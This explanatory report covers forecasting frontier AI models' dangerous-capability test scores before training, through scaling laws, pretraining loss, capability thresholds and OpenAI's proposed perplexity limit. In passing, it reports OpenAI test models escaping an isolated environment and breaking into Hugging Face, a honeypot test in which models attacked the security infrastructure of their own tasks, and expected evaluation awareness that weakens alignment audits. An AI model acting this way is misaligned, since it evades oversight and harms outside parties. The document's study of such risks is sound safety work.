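# Predicting a frontier model's dangerous-capability test results before it is trained

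## What would have to be predicted, and what is known before training starts?

A pre-training capability forecast is an estimate, made before a developer starts an expensive training run, of how well the finished AI model will do at things that could cause severe harm. It concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, which a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build. Developers worry most about models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, and automate AI research. They already measure these abilities once a model exists, but it is much less clear how much of the result anyone can know before committing chips to the training run.

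Waiting for the finished model is risky because harm can come before release. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test, one of them unreleased, escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, as Transformer reported in *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. The intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI didn't notice suspicious activity until 19 July, according to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*.

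### From cluster to test score

Developers build a frontier model in stages that cost very different amounts. They first build or rent a cluster, which is one or more data centres full of AI chips. This commits a huge sum of money, but not to any particular model, because the same chips could train a different model or serve customers.

Once they have the cluster, researchers train small models, each at a tiny fraction of the final model's cost, to choose the data mixture, architecture and training settings. A series of these models trained with the same recipe at increasing scale is called a model ladder. Researchers can use its results to fit a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's loss (its average prediction error) or test score to its compute, size or amount of data.

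Then the developer launches pretraining, the first and usually the largest training stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a very large body of text and code. This is the first time a large amount of compute goes into one specific model, and that compute can't be recovered if the result is disappointing or alarming. The usual measure of a run's size is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. Planners can calculate it beforehand by multiplying the number of chips, the operations each chip can do per second, the share of that speed the run achieves in practice, and the run's length in seconds. For example, a hypothetical 90-day run on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, would use about 3 × 10^26 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation.

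A freshly pretrained model is good at continuing text but fairly bad at doing jobs. Post-training, which covers all training after pretraining, makes it useful, partly through fine-tuning on examples and partly through reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model gets rewards for succeeding at tasks. A big RL run is now a separate commitment of compute, with its own launch decision. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned RL run was on hold while it did smaller-scale training and evaluations. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it restarted a large RL run on 28 August. A month after the restart, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run.

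"Before training" can mean before pretraining, when the developer has plans and small models, or before the big RL run, when it also has the pretrained model and can test it and try post-training it on a small scale. Forecasting should be much easier at the later point, but by then the developer has already used the pretraining compute. Some improvements happen without either run. OpenAI noted in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that advances in reasoning let it improve models "sometimes without major new training runs".

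Elicitation and evaluation come last. Elicitation means the prompts, tools, fine-tuning and computing time that evaluators use to get a model's best performance. A model that fails a hacking task from a bare prompt may well pass it with a command line, a debugger and a few hundred attempts. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how late outside testing can happen. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risk, got access to OpenAI's model on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. By the time SecureBio had a score, OpenAI had already used the compute for pretraining and for most or all of the RL.

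### What the tests measure

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do things that would enable severe harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry body's survey of practice among large developers, covers a wide range of these evaluations. The quickest compare a new model with older ones on standard benchmarks, which takes days. Others target a skill that experts regard as a bottleneck to real harm, such as laboratory work that a novice would normally get wrong. The most realistic simulate a large part of an attack. Some novices attempt it with the model and others without it, and the evaluators compare the groups' success rates.

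Developers use the results to help decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which they have said they will require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two such thresholds. High requires safeguards before release, and Critical also requires them during development, so a developer that discovers a Critical capability only by testing the finished model should already have had those safeguards in place.

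OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, for example, doesn't include a percentage score. A model crosses it if it can find and build working exploits for previously unknown flaws, of all severity levels, in many hardened critical systems without human help. A model also crosses it if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets, from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. To judge whether GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, met this threshold, OpenAI ran ExploitBench, a benchmark on which a model has to turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits. Astra scored 100 per cent, but a perfect score doesn't show how far a model's abilities extend beyond the test. OpenAI also worried about contamination, the possibility that test material was in the training data.

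The company therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. All 20 had become public between June and August 2026. An attempt succeeds if it achieves arbitrary code execution, which means making the target machine run any instructions the attacker chooses. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that, on an internal test with V8 and Chrome flaws from those months, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 31.5 per cent of attempts and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in 53.5 per cent.

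OpenAI based its verdict on those percentages together with expert-led tests of GPT-6 Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, in which the model found unknown flaws and chained them into working attacks. Both models are rated Critical, one with a score of 31.5 percent and the other with 53.5 percent. Yet Infobae reported that no model solved any of the 15 hardest challenges in an evaluation by the security firm Irregular. A forecaster who had predicted either percentage exactly would still have had to guess which side of the threshold it fell on.

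In the biology example, the second of three risk tiers in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers a model that gives novices meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating known biological or chemical threats. One relevant test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of difficult virology questions, some of them about practical laboratory work. SecureBio measured an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra at about 61 per cent, against an expert baseline of 21.6 per cent. A high score can't show that a novice would succeed in the laboratory. A low score is more useful because it suggests that the model lacks knowledge the novice would need, and the Frontier Model Forum accordingly treats expert-level performance as a natural threshold for ruling risk out. Because the model scored nearly three times the expert baseline, VCT is now of little use for ruling risk out.

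OpenAI describes a similar general procedure. It decides in advance what level of performance on each proxy test would indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. Some tests can help rule that out, but passing them doesn't establish that a model has crossed the threshold, and OpenAI also weighs expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out harmful abilities) and outside evaluations. It treats the capabilities found in any single round of elicitation as a lower bound. As a precaution, it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out.

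A developer applies stronger safeguards when it can no longer show that its model falls short of a dangerous-capability threshold. This makes the forecaster's job easier, because that point comes no later than the dangerous ability itself and depends more directly on test scores. Forecasters can also see which scores to predict. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanies the model, uses one group of biology tests for the High threshold and another for the Critical threshold, and lists the rest as informational.

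A score also applies only to a particular configuration of a model, so a forecast can be checked afterwards only if it names the configuration. SecureBio tried to get GPT-6.2 Astra to help evade the screening that DNA-synthesis companies apply to orders. With the external biological filters off, an initial variant refused 2.1 per cent of requests and an updated variant refused all of them. The VCT figure leaves out questions that the model refused.

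### The day before the run

Before pretraining starts, the developer knows the planned compute (from the multiplication above), the pretraining recipe, and all or most of the data it will use. It also has the results of its small runs and the scores of earlier models, its own and other people's, on whatever tests exist. According to the Frontier Model Forum, companies already use facts of this kind to flag runs in advance. Teams consider the expected compute, whether the model is to be a major launch, which modalities it will handle, and any "compute multipliers", which are improvements in architecture or algorithms that make the same compute more effective. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template policy from an organisation that evaluates AI models, is more ambitious. A developer that adopts it sets benchmark scores as limits and commits to fitting scaling laws for how much training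 compute its models would need to exceed them.

Most of what the developer doesn't know concerns what happens after pretraining. Researchers may keep changing the post-training recipe until shortly before release, and some of the tasks they will reward may not exist yet. The developer also hasn't settled which tools the model will get, such as a browser, a code debugger, or other copies of itself to work with. If someone comes up with a new training idea in the meantime, small runs under the old recipe will be evidence about a model the developer no longer intends to build. Elicitation also continues after release, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that better prompting or tools may bring out abilities months later that couldn't be elicited at launch.

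Sometimes the test doesn't exist yet either. In the spring of 2026, nobody could have forecast Astra's score on a benchmark made of flaws that became public that summer. At best, a forecaster could have predicted its performance on exploit tasks of about that difficulty and hoped that the eventual test resembled them.

Before training starts, the developer's best information describes the pretraining run, but dangerous-capability tests score a post-trained model with access to tools. Testing the model partway through training doesn't fully solve this problem, since a benchmark may reveal little about an early-stage model before fine-tuning. In April 2025 the Frontier Model Forum wrote that the science of capability prediction "remains nascent", and that extrapolating final capabilities from early training snapshots was challenging.

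### Three things people mean by prediction

"Predicting dangerous capabilities" can refer to three separate tasks, and a good record at one of them is weak evidence about the others.

The narrowest prediction is the score that one planned model, with a given amount of compute and a given training recipe, will get on an existing test such as the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). The developer controls most of the inputs, and the error can be measured in percentage points. METR's template instead fixes the score and solves for the compute needed to reach it.

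Predicting when the best model anywhere will reach a given score is a different task, whose answer is a date and whose error is measured in months. The date depends on rivals' budgets, chip supply and release decisions, none of which a single developer fully knows. A forecaster can attempt the prediction by extrapolating from past record scores, without knowing anything about the next model's design. But a company can't tell from that trend whether its own next model will reach the score.

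How many months a forecast is off by depends on its error in points and on how fast scores are changing, which varies a great deal from test to test. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about eleven weeks after announcing on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra was Critical. Between the two models, the score on the internal exploit test rose by 22 points, on Infobae's figures, while the VCT score rose by roughly three, on SecureBio's. At those rates, a forecast that misses by ten points is about five weeks out on the exploit test and about eight months out on VCT. Two models from one company make a poor trend, so these rates are unreliable, but they show why "accurate to within ten points" means little unless the test is specified. Scores can also fall. In variants without biological safeguards, GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor at evading DNA screening, at 69.8 per cent against 72.8.

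A forecast would also have to cover the appearance of abilities that nobody yet tests for, which have no past scores to extrapolate. Something close to this happened in 2026, when OpenAI built a "honeypot" test for a behaviour after it had appeared in the Hugging Face break-in. The test checks whether a model facing very hard exploit tasks will attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. The parallel isn't exact, because the test measures what a model is inclined to do as well as what it can do.

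A model with unimpressive scores can also have new kinds of ability. The Frontier Model Forum gives computer use and extended reasoning as examples that may need their own assessments, even where the model looks weaker on older benchmarks. Developers can do threat modelling ahead of time, asking specialists which obstacles to an attack a new ability might remove. This gives them a list of tests to write, but not a probability.

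## How well can pretraining loss be forecast, and what does it reveal about capabilities?

A developer knows more about the pretraining run than about anything that comes after it, so pretraining loss is the obvious first thing to forecast. Researchers measure it on text the model hasn't seen before. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so a model that gave "chocolate" a 20 per cent chance has a loss of 1.61, and one that gave it 50 per cent has a loss of 0.69. Pretraining loss is the average over every token in the test text. Researchers also call this average cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity, and perplexity is its exponential.

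Loss is much easier to forecast than a hacking score. A test text of a million tokens gives a million small measurements, and even a tiny model gets a meaningful loss, which falls a little whenever the model improves. A hacking test with 20 tasks gives only 20 measurements, and a tiny model will probably fail every task.

### The formula and a worked example

Kaplan and colleagues showed in 2020 that the loss of language models falls predictably over many orders of magnitude as they grow. The most widely used formula for this, according to Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, is the one that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind popularised in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

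L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A/N^a is the loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the loss due to its limited training data. Both terms are power laws, so doubling N shrinks the first by the same fraction however large N already is. E is the irreducible loss, which no model can get below because text isn't fully predictable. For example, many different words could follow "I really like".

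Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla, the formula predicts a loss of 1.69 + 0.0835 (the size term) + 0.1632 (the data term), or about 1.937.

Now suppose DeepMind had used ten times the compute. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so if parameters and data grow at the same rate, each grows by the square root of ten, to 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. The size term falls to 0.0564 and the data term to 0.1182, for a loss of 1.865. The loss is lower by 0.072, or less than 4 per cent, which is equivalent to the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token rising from 14.4 to 15.5 per cent.

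The percentage drop in total loss is small because most of the initial 1.937 was irreducible. The part that training can remove fell by 29 per cent, from 0.247 to 0.175. Whether that is a large improvement depends on what the model learned to achieve it, which the formula does not describe.

In practice, the formula's E is also hard to estimate precisely. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data points from a chart in the DeepMind paper and found that the published estimates didn't fit them well. Their fit of the same formula gave E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. They also thought the original confidence intervals were implausibly narrow, because intervals that narrow would have required more than 600,000 training runs and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500.

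| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters and tokens | Loss, Hoffmann and colleagues' fit | Loss, Besiroglu and colleagues' fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10^23 (Chinchilla) | 70 billion, 1.4 trillion | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| 5.9 × 10^24 | 221 billion, 4.4 trillion | 1.865 | 1.921 |
| 5.9 × 10^25 | 700 billion, 14 trillion | 1.814 | 1.886 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.690 | 1.817 |

The corrected fit still supports the original paper's main advice, to grow parameters and data at about the same rate. But the two fits give seriously different forecasts, even though they describe the same experiments. At a hundred times Chinchilla's compute, their predicted losses differ by 0.072, which is as much as the original fit predicts loss would fall with a tenfold increase in compute. The original fit also predicts a loss of 1.814 there, which is lower than the corrected fit allows for a model of any size.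 A run that size is no longer big, since the hypothetical 90-day run on 100,000 chips would use about 500 times Chinchilla's compute.

### GPT-4, and when small runs mislead

The best-known successful forecast is OpenAI's for GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a simpler formula, L = aC^b + c, in which C is training compute, b is negative and c is the irreducible loss. OpenAI fitted it to small models trained with the same methods as GPT-4, each using at most about a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It measured loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. The curve predicted GPT-4's final loss very accurately, and OpenAI used similar runs to forecast the model's score on a set of coding problems.

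This impressive result shows that a developer can extrapolate loss very far if it keeps the training recipe steady. But it is one case, which OpenAI chose to publish, and a company whose forecast had missed badly might well not have published it. OpenAI also made the prediction shortly after the run had started, so it didn't have the number when it committed the compute. It could have made the same forecast earlier, because the forecast used no partial results from the run.

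Other researchers have been much less successful. Lourie and colleagues recount that the two most influential studies of scaling contradicted each other. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that parameters should grow much faster than data, so developers trained several early language models on too little text before Hoffmann and colleagues corrected the advice. Later work traced the disagreement to seemingly trivial choices, such as which parameters to count and how long to spend raising the learning rate at the start of training. A survey of the field found that many published scaling laws were hard to reproduce and that laws built on models of 100 million parameters or fewer were unreliable.

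Lourie and colleagues blame poor tuning for most of this. Researchers tune a model by choosing its hyperparameters, which are training settings such as the learning rate (how far the model adjusts after each batch of text). The team trained models of 4 million to 34 million parameters under many different settings, fitted a scaling law to the best results, and checked it on a model of 268 million parameters. With four combinations of settings at each size, they saw no scaling law. With 16, they still couldn't estimate one reliably. With 64, the law was clear but extrapolated badly, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one.

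Small models are harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9 per cent of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. If a researcher tunes every size with the same lack of care, the small models will therefore look worse than they should next to the larger ones, which will tend to exaggerate the benefit of scale. Tuning the small models more thoroughly would reduce this bias and takes relatively little compute. By one estimate, a single run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million, or 65,536 runs with 4 million.

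Even with careful tuning, Lourie and colleagues found that scaling laws fitted to different samples of 128 runs at four small sizes agreed near the data but diverged farther from it. They diverged because each sample gave a different estimate of the irreducible loss, which is also what separates the two Chinchilla fits. Small models provide very little information about the irreducible loss because their own losses are still far above it.

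Assumptions about the floor can even change which of two designs looks better. Lourie and colleagues compared two placements of a network's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside it within a workable range. They analysed the same runs in two ways. When they let each design have its own floor, post-norm appeared to overtake pre-norm at sizes beyond any they had tested. When they assumed a shared floor, pre-norm stayed ahead.

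These models were very small. A frontier developer can afford to train a ladder of models that reaches billions of parameters, so its forecasts are probably much better. This is hard to check because companies rarely publish a loss forecast alongside the outcome.

### "Perplexity and Intelligence"

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's internal loss figures for models from GPT-3.5 onward. The losses are measured on OpenAI's own code, as in the GPT-4 forecast. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes this test text as a fixed snapshot held out of training. Code is much more predictable than general web text, so these figures are far lower than Chinchilla's and the two aren't directly comparable.

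Pachocki thinks of pretraining as creating a mind whose abilities are mostly hidden. Prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then draw some of them out. On this view, loss tracks the underlying intelligence and stays useful for longer than any benchmark. Giving GPT-2 a modern exploit test would make little sense, and the benchmarks of GPT-2's day were largely useless by the time of GPT-4. He matches losses to abilities over the company's history as follows. The middle column converts each loss into the typical probability given to the correct next token.

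| Log-perplexity on OpenAI's code | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation; the basis of the first ChatGPT |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive use of step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 (recent models) | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
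| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected) | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

For more than a year, OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics to evaluate them. Once it upgraded to a model with a loss of 0.76, solutions to problems that some of the staff had thought about for a long time started appearing one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki argues that something similar could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027, and that work on alignment and monitoring probably wouldn't keep up.

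Pachocki writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these particular losses. He expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. He has a forecast for the loss and perhaps the best view of the data in the world, but he doesn't know what those abilities will be, and he adds that OpenAI may not be testing for them today. He also expects models in that range to be better at noticing when someone is testing them, and the main current methods of auditing alignment to work less well.

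The loss forecasts would also have to be quite precise. The window is 0.02 wide, and 0.8 is only 0.04 away from the loss of the model that began solving open problems. The two Chinchilla fits differ by 0.037 even at the size of the model DeepMind built. The comparison is rough because the losses are for different texts, but an error that large could easily put a run on the wrong side of the window.

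Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and hold off going past it until they have reached a specific milestone in overseeing their models. His example is a new method to follow chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He also wants developers to agree on how to evaluate models past this limit, and how to attack each other's safety arguments for them, by the time anyone first uses one.

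An advantage of limiting loss is that a developer can estimate before a run whether it will cross the limit, which is much harder to do for exploit scores. But the proposal has no numbers yet. PYMNTS, a business news site, noted that Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Reuters reported that he also left open what the milestone would be, how anyone would measure it and who would verify it.

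### What the curve leaves out

Many of the replies were friendly. The blogger thezvi (2026) collected several in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, including one from Ajeya Cotra of METR, who called perplexity a natural metric to track and to set limits around. A colleague of hers, speaking personally, thought a limit on perplexity would be much better than one on compute, because a large part of recent progress comes from getting more out of the same compute. A cap on loss would catch those gains, which a cap on FLOP would miss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, replied that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would fall where on the chart, putting more harshly what Pachocki had already admitted.

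thezvi also asked how much of the match between loss and ability is cause and effect. Mathematical ability did jump when OpenAI moved to a model with a lower loss. But nearly everything about these models was improving over the same period, including the post-training, the tools and the amount of computing time they could spend on a problem. Any quantity that improved along with them would line up with the same milestones.

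Models with similar losses can differ greatly in capability. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, both on the published curve, came out almost three years apart, and thezvi points out that their losses differed little. A forecaster who knew only GPT-5.2's loss in advance would have expected it to be about as capable as GPT-4. It was far more capable, and thezvi credits almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period to post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Pachocki concedes that reasoning step by step before answering makes a model drastically more capable without changing its loss on the test text.

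After that, the loss began falling quickly with GPT-5.3. Pachocki attributes the acceleration in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investments in compute, and less to automation, though he says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. Outsiders can't separate these causes. The chart plots loss against date, and Raschka would like to see it with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without that, nobody outside OpenAI can fit a scaling law to the figures or use them to forecast the next model.

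The flat stretch may also be partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured the curve, a worry that thezvi attributes to the philosopher Toby Ord. thezvi doubts this but allows that it's possible, and notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it's unclear whether the chart corrects for the change.

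Suppose one tokenizer cuts a 1,000-byte file into 250 tokens, and a model has an average loss of 0.80 per token, for a total loss of 250 × 0.80, or 200. Another tokenizer uses longer pieces and cuts the same file into 200 tokens. An equally good model would have the same total loss, but its average would be 1.00. That difference of 0.20 comes entirely from the tokenizers, and it is about the distance between GPT-3.5 and the recent models on OpenAI's chart. If the newer tokenizer does use longer pieces on this code, and OpenAI made no correction, then the later models look worse than they are, and some of the progress that seems to be missing after GPT-4 did happen.

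The usual way to avoid this problem is to report bits per byte, which is the total loss divided by the number of bytes in the file, and then by 0.693 to convert from natural logarithms to bits. The number of bytes doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Both models in the example have a loss of 0.289 bits per byte. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, suggested this measure for future comparisons between companies when he answered OpenAI's call on the day the essay appeared.

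Suleyman didn't need it for his own model, because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had permission to use OpenAI's test set. He reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base, which he described as roughly comparable to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard*, adds that the company's older MAI-1 Base scored 0.878, and that the figures are Microsoft's own. The arrangement would be hard to repeat, since Suleyman called the access to OpenAI's dataset a special case. In a post of 30 November, thezvi was still urging Anthropic and Google to publish anything at all.

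Switching to bits per byte would remove the tokenizer problem, but the companies would still have to agree on a test text. Pachocki recognises that developers use different ones. He chose OpenAI's internal code because the company relies on it most. That choice suits a company that sells coding agents, but a low loss on code is weaker evidence about a model's knowledge of viruses than about its coding ability.

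Pachocki also admits that he doesn't know the irreducible loss of his dataset, so he can't tell what share of the removable loss an improvement eliminates. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 eliminates 15 per cent of it if the irreducible loss is 0.30, but 44 per cent if it is 0.60. Pachocki expects that as models approach the irreducible loss, their loss will fall more slowly, but each small reduction will correspond to a larger gain in intelligence. If so, an apparently flattening loss curve would be no reason for less caution, and a limit set a fixed distance below the loss of today's models could prove either too strict or far too permissive.

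A more basic objection is that loss doesn't measure danger. PYMNTS cites researchers at Google DeepMind who say that a low score doesn't prove that a model is accurate. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, argues that a measure of how well a model compresses text can't show what an agent will do with access to real systems. He would rather test, in isolated environments, whether models complete tasks and respect the limits on their privileges. This is clearly a better way to decide whether a finished model is safe. But it requires the model to exist, and Pachocki did say that the limits should rest on other measurements as well. A loss limit makes most sense as an early tripwire that would make a developer stop and test.

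### Does equal loss mean equal ability?

A tripwire of that kind still requires a reliable connection between loss and what a model can do. The best evidence for one comes from Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025), who found that models with equal pretraining loss have equal capabilities if they trained on the same data. This held even when the models differed in size, hyperparameters, architecture or tokenizer. Lourie and colleagues call this result the perplexity-capability correspondence. It makes some intuitive sense, because two models that trained on the same text and predict it equally well have probably learned much the same things from it.

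Lourie and colleagues compared pre-norm and post-norm models by plotting accuracy against loss on several simple tests, including a set of easy science questions. The points for both designs fell on one trend. The tests had to be easy because the models were tiny and would have failed anything harder. The result falls well short of showing that two frontier models with equal loss would be equally good at attacking a hardened browser. A developer comparing its own models, trained on the same data, would be best placed to find out.

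Loss stops tracking capability reliably once the training data change. If a developer replaced the virology papers in its training data with more code, the new model would probably predict OpenAI's code slightly better than the old one but do worse on a virology test. Anyone looking only at the loss would conclude that the model had become more capable overall. Pachocki gives a real example in a footnote, where he notes that GPT-2 and GPT-3's loss on code is a poor guide to their overall capability because of the text they were trained on.

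This casts doubt on reading OpenAI's chart as a single scale of intelligence. The models on it span about four years, and OpenAI probably changed its data mixture during that time. Raschka mentions adjusting the amount of code as one of the unglamorous ways companies still improve pretraining. If OpenAI increased the share of code over those years, loss on its codebase would have fallen faster than the models improved at other things. OpenAI hasn't published the mixtures, so outsiders can't tell how large this effect is.

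Microsoft's loss of 0.819 can be compared with that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model because, as Suleyman said, both were measured with the same tokenizer and test set. But Microsoft chose its own training data for MAI-2, so the similar loss doesn't establish that its base model has the same abilities. Faisal also reports Suleyman's claim, which nobody has independently verified, that MAI-2 outperforms the model behind GPT-5.6 with about a quarter of the training compute. If that is right, compute would be a worse guide to ability than loss, even when comparing models from different companies.

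Within one company and one data mixture, the correspondence between loss and capabilities is useful for forecasting. Suppose a developer has tested a model with a loss of 0.80 and found that it can write working exploits. If a new architecture is forecast to reach 0.80 with half the compute, the developer can expect the new base model to have the same potential before training it. Post-training could still change which capabilities the final model shows.

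A frontier run normally aims for a loss that no earlier model has reached, so no tested model has the same loss. That is why Pachocki can name the window of 0.68 to 0.70 but can't say which capabilities will appear in it. To predict a test score for a loss in that range, a forecaster has to work out how scores have changed with loss so far and extend that relation beyond the models already measured.

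## How is a test score forecast from smaller runs?

To extend the relation between loss and test scores to a planned run, forecasters usually train a series of smaller models, called a model ladder, give them all the same test, and extrapolate from the results. A two-step forecast predicts loss from compute and then the test score from loss, while a direct forecast predicts the score from compute alone. Both can be made before pretraining starts. Some newer methods have very small reported errors, but a few of them can be used only after the run being forecast has started.

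### The two-step forecast

Two-step forecasts usually use task loss, which is the model's loss on the correct answers to the test itself, though they can use general pretraining loss instead. For example, HellaSwag tests common sense about everyday events. One of its questions describes a woman outside with a bucket and a dog that is trying to avoid a bath, then offers four endings. In the correct ending, she "gets the dog wet, then it runs away again". A researcher gives the model the question followed by this ending. The task loss is the model's total loss on the ending's tokens, divided by the ending's length in bytes.

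To score the model, the researcher calculates the same loss for the three wrong endings and marks the question correct if the right ending has the lowest loss. This format, called ranked classification, suits small models. Asking for a letter from A to D is closer to how people use large models, but Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, note that models can't answer this way until they have several billion parameters.

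The first step fits the small models' task losses with the same kind of formula that Hoffmann and colleagues used for pretraining loss:

task loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The forecaster estimates the other five numbers from the ladder, separately for each test. Some forecasters use training compute in place of N and D.

The second step fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, from task loss to accuracy:

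accuracy = F + H / (1 + e^(k(L − M)))

L is the task loss. F is the accuracy floor, which is close to the score from guessing, and H is the difference between the floor and the ceiling. M is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between the two, and k sets how sharply accuracy changes around that point. When L is far above M, the exponential is very large and accuracy stays near F, and when L is far below M, the exponential is close to zero and accuracy approaches F + H. To make a forecast, the researcher puts the planned model's N and D into the first formula and the resulting loss into the second.

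Forecasting task loss first is useful because task loss, like pretraining loss, is informative even for weak models. A model that gives the right ending a probability of one in a thousand has a much lower task loss than one that gives it one in a million, though both may get the question wrong.

### Llama 3 and OLMo 2

Meta applied this method to the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta first trained small models, ranging from 40 million to 16 billion parameters, with between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP. At each level of compute, the researchers estimated which model size gave the lowest loss. They used these best-sized models to relate training compute to task loss on ARC Challenge, a set of hard grade-school science questions. The 405-billion-parameter model would use 3,800 times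 as much compute as the largest small run.

Meta also used its older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute than the small runs, to fit the sigmoid. The forecast was slightly too low. Meta called it quite accurate but gave no figure for the error and showed the result for only this benchmark.

The Llama 2 models probably helped a lot, because they filled in a part of the sigmoid that the small models couldn't reach. Only the loss had to be extrapolated over the full distance. Any developer with a previous generation of models can do the same, unless the test measures something that generation couldn't do at all. Encouragingly, Llama 2's results were usable even though Meta had trained those models on a different data mixture with a different tokenizer. Task loss may carry over between data mixtures better than general pretraining loss does, because it is measured on the test's own answers.

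Bhagia and colleagues published a much fuller account. They forecast two models from OLMo 2, an openly documented family: one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens, and one with 13 billion trained on 5 trillion. Their ladder of smaller models had four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They trained each size on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter, which gave 16 models. The whole ladder used 5.2 × 10^21 FLOP, or 3.2 per cent of the compute of the 7-billion run and 1.3 per cent of the 13-billion run. The 13-billion run used about 200 times as much compute as the largest run on the ladder.

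The researchers used 16 finished models for the first step. For the second, they also used checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training, which gave them about 1,400 pairs of loss and accuracy. They discarded data from the first tenth of each run as too noisy and added one artificial point, an accuracy of 100 per cent at a loss of zero, to keep the curve sensible where they had no data.

The table shows Bhagia and colleagues' forecast errors for the 7-billion-parameter model. The middle columns show the error for each step separately, and the last column shows it for the complete forecast.

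| Test | Error in task loss | Error in accuracy when given the true loss | Error in the full forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 2.0% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| HellaSwag (everyday events) | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 4.3% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| CommonsenseQA (general common sense) | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
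| ARC-Easy (school science) | 13.3% | 4.5% | 9.4% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 1.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% |

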